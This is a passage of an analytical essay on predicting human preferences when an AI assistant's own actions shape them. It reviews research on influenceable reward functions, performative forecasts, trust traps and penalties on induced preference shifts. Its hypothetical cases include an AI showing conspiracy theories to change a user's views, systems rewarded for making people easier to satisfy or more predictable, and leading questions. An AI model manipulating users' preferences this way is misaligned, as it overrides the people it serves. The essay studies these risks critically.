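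Preferences made in the act of choosing can still be predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected the reversals, and a drift model could forecast them if it treated the form of the question as part of the context. These forecasts are harder to use when nobody asks a question. An assistant that has to give a student one of the bets may know that she would choose the safer one but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. It could follow the first forecast because giving her a bet is more like choosing than selling. That is a sensible convention, but it does not show that she already preferred the safer bet.

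Consultation has the same problem, because the assistant has to choose how to word its question. Asking Ruth which flight she wants may make her think about sleep, while asking what she would pay to avoid the overnight flight may make her think about money. Either answer is real input, but not a neutral reading of her preferences.

### Working out a preference in conversation

People can also form a preference through longer reflection. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that helps people do this by talking with a language model, GPT-3.5. In their first study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent gather apples in a small grid of orchards owned by different agents, and said whether it was behaving respectfully and why. The language model guessed which features of the agent's behaviour each participant was relying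 on and suggested others to consider. Participants could then revise their views, and they explained their judgement of another example that the model was uncertain about.

The conversation averaged about 16 minutes. Each participant then labelled 50 new scenarios, and the researchers tested how well a language model could predict 20 of the labels after reading the conversation. They compared this model with one that had seen the participant's comments on examples but no reflective dialogue. The second study used the same method with nine people and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another.

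| Method | Respectful behaviour | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The language model with reflective dialogue did better compared with the neural networks where people disagreed more. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of participants used the same set. A network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance. Participants agreed more about the car dilemmas, where 30 plain labels predicted a person's answers better than the conversation did.

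In interviews, several participants said their idea of respect had changed during the first study. Some had begun with simple rules, such as staying in one's own orchard, and added to them after seeing examples that did not fit. The language model's suggestions led some people to reconsider, while others kept their original view. Seven of the 21 participants went back through the examples to revise their answers, compared with one of nine in the second study.

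These results do not show how much the conversation changed anyone's preferences, because everyone had the conversation before labelling the scenarios. The model with the dialogue may also have done better simply because it was given more of each person's reasoning. A group that labelled scenarios both before and after the conversation would help separate these explanations.

### Predicting how a preference will take shape

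A model of this process would have to predict the conversation as well as the person. It could simulate Ruth's answers, the suggestions she would hear, her reactions to them and the definition of respect she would reach. If most simulated conversations led to the same definition, the forecast might be accurate even though she had not yet formed the preference. If the definition depended on which suggestion came first, the model would need their order as an input.

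Researchers could test this by having a model predict each participant's labels before the conversation. They could also assign the suggestions at random. If people who heard different suggestions ended up with different definitions, and the model predicted those differences, it would capture something about how preferences form. That would not identify the one definition a participant would have reached without help, and there may be no such definition.

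A successful test would mean that the conversation gave the AI little new evidence about the participant. She might still need the conversation, because predicting where her reflection would lead is different from her reflecting. Without it, she could not explain the definition, defend it or notice when it stopped suiting her. She could instead read the AI's prediction and decide whether she agreed, which would be quicker than a 16-minute conversation but would still require her input.

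## When acting on a forecast changes the preference

Ruth's preferences may depend on what her assistant does with its forecast, whereas a tide table has no effect on the tide. Suppose she starts visiting a client in New York, which she can reach from Boston by train or by plane. If the assistant predicts that she will come to prefer the train, it books trains. She gets used to working on board, and may come to prefer the train for that reason. If the assistant had predicted that she would prefer the plane and booked flights, she might have got used to flying instead.

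The context in a drift model therefore has two parts, what the rest of the world does (*w*) and what the assistant does (*a*):

*s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *w*, *a*).

Line 3 of the argument for redundancy assumes that the AI can learn the rule *f* and see the context. It may be able to see *w*, but *a* is its own action, which it has to choose. It can't complete its forecast of Ruth's later preferences until it has decided what to do, and it was supposed to use the forecast to make that decision.

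### A model in which an AI can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes this situation with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process represents an agent that acts step by step and collects a score, or reward, for each step. The dynamic version has these parts:

- states *x* of the outside world, such as where Ruth is and which tickets she holds
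- actions *a* that the AI can take
- a family of reward functions *R*_θ, one for each "cognitive state" θ that the person could be in, including her tastes, beliefs and moods
- transition probabilities p(*x*′, θ′ | *x*, θ, *a*), which give the chance of each next state of the world and of the person

The next cognitive state θ′ depends on the AI's action *a*, so the action can change how the person will score later actions. The researchers assume that the reward functions and transition probabilities are known, which in effect gives the AI a perfect drift model.

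In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each one at +100. If the AI stops showing them, he goes back to his original views.

Suppose doing nothing scores zero and the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories for ten steps. His preferences change after the first step, so scoring each step by his preferences at that step gives −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. His original preferences would give every step −100, for a total of −1,000, while his later preferences would give a total of +1,000. Even an exact prediction of all this doesn't determine whether the AI should begin, because that depends on which preferences are used. If the AI maximises the total scored by his preferences at each step, it will begin whenever it has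 more than two steps left.

Most people would say it should leave Bob alone. But the same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the others, and many parents would make her go. The researchers also point out that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. So the right answer depends on something that the transition probabilities and scores do not contain.

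### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

The researchers compare eight notions of what it would mean for an AI to serve someone whose preferences change. Each is a rule for judging a whole course of events, and each must specify which of the person's actual or possible preferences to use.

| Notion | Preferences that judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
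| Final reward | Those she has at the end | The AI gains by shaping the final judge |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | The AI may lock them in, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | It rules out improving on that course, and harmful influence remains possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that moment, provided the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | The AI may be able to do very little |
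| Myopic reward | Those she has at that moment, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable and can still manipulate her |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, none of which may judge the result worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

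The initial-reward rule can give an AI reason to change a person's preferences, even though it ignores their later ones. The researchers illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he hates it and scores each step at −10. Because the rule counts only his original ambition, the assistant should keep encouraging him for as long as it can.

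The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between versions of the person. It accepts a plan only if the plan is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences she could come to have. Among those plans, it looks for one that no other plan beats under some preferences without being worse under others. An AI following this rule would never show Bob a conspiracy theory, but it would also never take the child to her first piano lesson if she would otherwise go on hating the idea.

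The researchers conclude that all eight rules either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Simple examples can show that a rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The researchers are hopeful that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs without a perfect rule, as people do when they help friends whose tastes are changing. But they stress that the difficulty remains even with full knowledge of how the person's preferences change.

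### More than one accurate forecast

Several different forecasts may each come true if the AI acts on them. A defender of the argument might reply that the AI should make the forecast that turns out to be true, but that rule would not help it choose among them.

Let *p* be the assistant's forecast of how strongly Ruth will prefer the train, from 0 (she always wants to fly) to 1 (she always wants the train). The assistant books a share *p* of her trips by train, and she gets used to whatever she rides. Suppose the strength of her later preference is

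*g*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A forecast is accurate if it equals the preference that results from it, so *g*(*p*) = *p*. This rearranges to

*p*(2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*) = 0,

which has three solutions: 0, ½ and 1. If the assistant predicts 0, it books only flights, and she ends up always wanting to fly. If it predicts 1, she ends up always wanting the train. If it predicts ½, it divides her trips equally and she remains undecided. All three forecasts are exactly right.

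They differ in what happens after a small error. If the assistant starts with a forecast of 0.6 and uses each result as its next forecast, Ruth's preference goes to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90, 0.97 and almost 1. From 0.4, it falls to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10, 0.03 and almost 0. The forecasts 0 and 1 are *stable* because nearby forecasts move towards them, while even the slightest error at ½ grows. The assistant's first guess thus decides how Ruth will travel for years, and accuracy is no basis for choosing between the two futures because the assistant's record will look excellent in both.

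Economists met this problem with public forecasts, which can change the behaviour they describe. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that such a forecast can still be correct. If *P* is the published prediction, *R*(*P*) is the resulting outcome, and *R* is continuous and bounded, then some *P* satisfies *R*(*P*) = *P*. Herbert Simon published a similar result about election polls in the same year. When the prediction and the outcome are both single numbers between 0 and 1, a graph shows why such a *P* exists. The curve of *R* starts on or above the diagonal line *R*(*P*) = *P* and ends on or below it, so a curve without gaps must meet the line somewhere. The theorem guarantees at least one meeting point, and *g* has three.

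*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out how much the forecaster has to know to find that point, including how far people will believe the prediction. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in markets with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

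A more recent result is more encouraging for forecasting. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that an algorithm can learn forecasts that are right on average just by making predictions and observing what happens, even if people's responses change abruptly, though it may have to choose its predictions partly at random. But he also shows that such forecasts can be useless. In his example, a forecast of about 50 percent is right on average but no better than a coin toss in any single case. A forecast of 0 or 100 percent would push people so strongly towards one outcome that it would be wrong only 1 percent of the time. An AI that learns by reducing its errors could therefore have an incentive to make people more predictable, whether or not that is good for them.

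In one experiment, a forecast became more accurate because people adapted to it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people a box containing $1 and a second box, which held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take it alone and was otherwise empty. They could take both boxes or only the second. In one study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results after each. The AI was a sham that always predicted "both" for some players and "only the second" for others, yet its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent.

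The rise came from players for whom the AI always predicted "both". Their second box was always empty, and more of them learned to take the dollar. They probably wanted money as much as before, so the experiment is evidence about choices, not preferences. Still, an observer who looked only at the AI's record could mistake people's adaptation for the AI's skill.

### What an AI stops seeing

Such mistakes are hard to correct if the AI has arranged the circumstances in which it observes people. Suppose the assistant is comparing two drift models. The first says that Ruth will come to prefer trains whatever she rides, and the second that she will come to prefer whatever she rides most. If the assistant books only trains, both models predict that she will like trains, so even a hundred enjoyable journeys won't help it tell which model is right. If it trusts the first model, it will keep booking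 trains and never see the evidence against that model.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the same point about feeds and chatbots. A user's repeated choice may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure, or both, and her next request to an assistant may partly reflect its previous replies. The precise counterpart in Perdomo's theory is *performative stability*. A forecasting rule is stable if no rival does better on the data the rule has produced. A rival might do much better on the data it would have produced, but nobody has collected that data.

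Asking Ruth whether she prefers the train would not show which model is right, because she would truthfully say yes under both. Checking a forecast therefore takes more than asking whether it came true. To tell the models apart, the assistant would have to book some flights or learn from similar people who had flown. Booking flights at random would be an experiment on Ruth, and she might reasonably want a say in that.

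Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a related problem for a whole society. Circumstances change, and the values that suit them, *E*, move at a steady speed *v*. A person's values, *V*, follow *E* as she learns from experience. Her assistant keeps a record of her values, *M*, and its influence pulls her towards that record:

change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

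change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, *w* is now how fast the person learns, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its record. In the long run, her values lag *E* by (α + λ)*v*/(λ*w*), and the record lags her values by *v*/λ. The table uses the researchers' default settings of λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002.

| Strength of the assistant's influence, α | How far her values trail behind circumstances | How far the record trails behind her values |
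|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Strong influence makes her six times as far out of date, but if the assistant checked its record against her honest answers, it would find the same small error in every row (last column). Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*, in which the person relies on the assistant because it agrees with her, though both are out of date. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides even the small disagreement that remains.

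The effect can spread to society. If institutions adjust to what most people value, a population that changes slowly also slows down its institutions. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". In their formula, if institutions adjust as fast as people learn, the speed of change is half of *v* without the assistants' influence, a third when α is 0.1, and a seventh when α is 0.5. A drift model trained on that society would correctly forecast that its values would hardly change.

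These results come from equations, not measurements of people. The model assumes that some values suit the times best and that the assistant pulls its user towards her past values. An assistant with a good drift model could instead pull her towards her predicted future values. That would reduce the lag if the prediction was right, but if it was wrong, her agreement would again be poor evidence, because the assistant had helped to produce it.

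### Putting the AI's influence into the forecast

The AI could include its own actions in the drift model, as the formula with *a* does. Ruth's assistant would then forecast that she will come to like trains if it books trains, and planes if it books planes. It would no longer mistake its own effect for her natural taste.

To learn how its actions change people's preferences, the assistant needs evidence about people who have been treated differently, whether by it or by someone else. It also needs a way to choose between the futures it has forecast. In the train example, Ruth could say which habit she would rather acquire, or tell the assistant to pick the cheaper one. For a change in her politics or career, the choice depends on how much weight her present and later selves should have, and no forecast of either self can settle that.

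Tomašev and colleagues suggest an assistant that weakens its influence on a person, and updates its record of her faster, whenever her values fall far behind her circumstances. This works well in their simulations, where the program has the exact value of *E*. Outside a simulation, somebody has to judge which values suit her circumstances, and people disagree widely about that.

### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

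Another reply is to limit how far the AI may move people from where they would have gone without it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) applies this to systems that choose what users see online. The method trains a model of how users' preferences change, uses it to predict the shifts a new system would cause before deployment, and penalises the system for straying from shifts its designers consider safe. The penalised systems stayed much closer to the safe shifts than the others. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a ground truth for preferences. They suggest checking whether the model predicts behaviour, but behaviour in contexts the system has chosen may not reveal the model's mistakes.

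Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, state such a limit formally. Let θₜ be the person's preference state at time *t*, π the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and π₀ a baseline policy. The AI's influence at time *t* is

Δₜ = *d*(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where *d* measures the distance between the two expected preference states. The AI has to keep the sum of all the Δₜ below a total *B* and each Δₜ below a maximum δ.

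Suppose Ruth's preference for the train would be 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 over three months without the assistant, and 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 with it. The differences are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.21, which add up to 0.39. If *B* is 0.3, the assistant has to change its plan. But if the baseline is a human travel agent whose bookings would have taken her to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.68, the differences add up to only 0.12, and the same plan is acceptable.

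The choice of baseline can therefore decide the case, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that it is a value judgement, as are *d*, *B* and δ. They suggest that an AI tutor might be better compared with a human tutor than with no tutor. They also warn that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose existing course includes addiction.

Comparing expected states can also hide a policy's influence. If a policy had an even chance of making Ruth want only trains or only planes, her expected preference would be ½. The policy's measured influence would be zero against a baseline that left her at ½, even though it was certain to push her to an extreme. Comparing the whole range of likely outcomes would avoid this.

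A penalty needs two kinds of human input. People have to set the baseline and the limits, and revise them when they prove wrong. The AI also needs data from people it has influenced less, because it can't observe what Ruth would have become without its influence. If everyone uses such an assistant, those data become hard to find.

The forecast does allow a better kind of consultation. The assistant could tell Ruth that if it keeps booking trains, by the autumn she will probably no longer want to fly, and ask whether she minds. She could then judge the change before it happens.

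### Preferences about how preferences change

People often have views about what they should come to want. A smoker may hope to lose the taste for cigarettes, and a new manager may hope never to care about the size of her office. An AI could follow these views instead of a general baseline.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Her first instruction expresses a preference about which of her future preferences should count. The assistant has to decide whether the second is the lapse she was guarding against or a real change of mind. The paper's framework cannot directly represent such preferences, because its reward functions score actions and states of the world but not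 changes from one reward function to another. The researchers suggest extending it to score those changes too.

Kanwal and Tran use "meta-preferences" for five constraints on an AI's influence over a person. The AI should not set her short-term wants against her deeper values or make her factual beliefs less accurate. The shift in her preferences should stay within the limits above, and she should endorse the outcome when she looks back. When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. Designers could adopt these constraints without asking any particular user, so the constraints are not necessarily her own preferences.

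The second constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because an AI could satisfy it by turning her into someone who approves. The limit on shifts reduces that danger, which is a reason to adopt the constraints together.

An AI might also try to forecast how a person will view changes in their own preferences, but its actions can influence those views too. Ruth may be glad she became a train person after a year of taking trains, and equally glad she didn't after a year of flying, so a forecast that she would approve would come true either way. The assistant would need to hear from her before either habit took hold, and let her withdraw what she said.

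### Questions influence people too

Consultation can also influence preferences, since the wording of a question can affect the preference a person constructs when answering it. Kanwal and Tran describe asking about preferences as itself an intervention.

A small push can have a large effect on someone who is undecided. In the train example, suppose that hearing "Are you still enjoying the train?" moves Ruth's preference for the train from 0.50 to 0.51, and the assistant then books according to its latest estimate. After a dozen rounds, her preference is above 0.99, and the leading question has had the same final effect as deliberately booking only trains.

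The effect of wording is easier to study than the effect of a year's bookings. A company could randomly assign customers different wordings and compare their answers within a day. Ruth can also see a question and object to its wording, whereas she may never notice which trips the assistant didn't offer.

The timing of a question matters as well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* warns that regularly relearning a person's preferences may not undo a lock-in, because by then she may sincerely ask for things to stay as they are. If the assistant first asks Ruth after a year of booking her on trains, she will tell it to continue, whereas asking before the first trip lets her influence which preference she ends up with.
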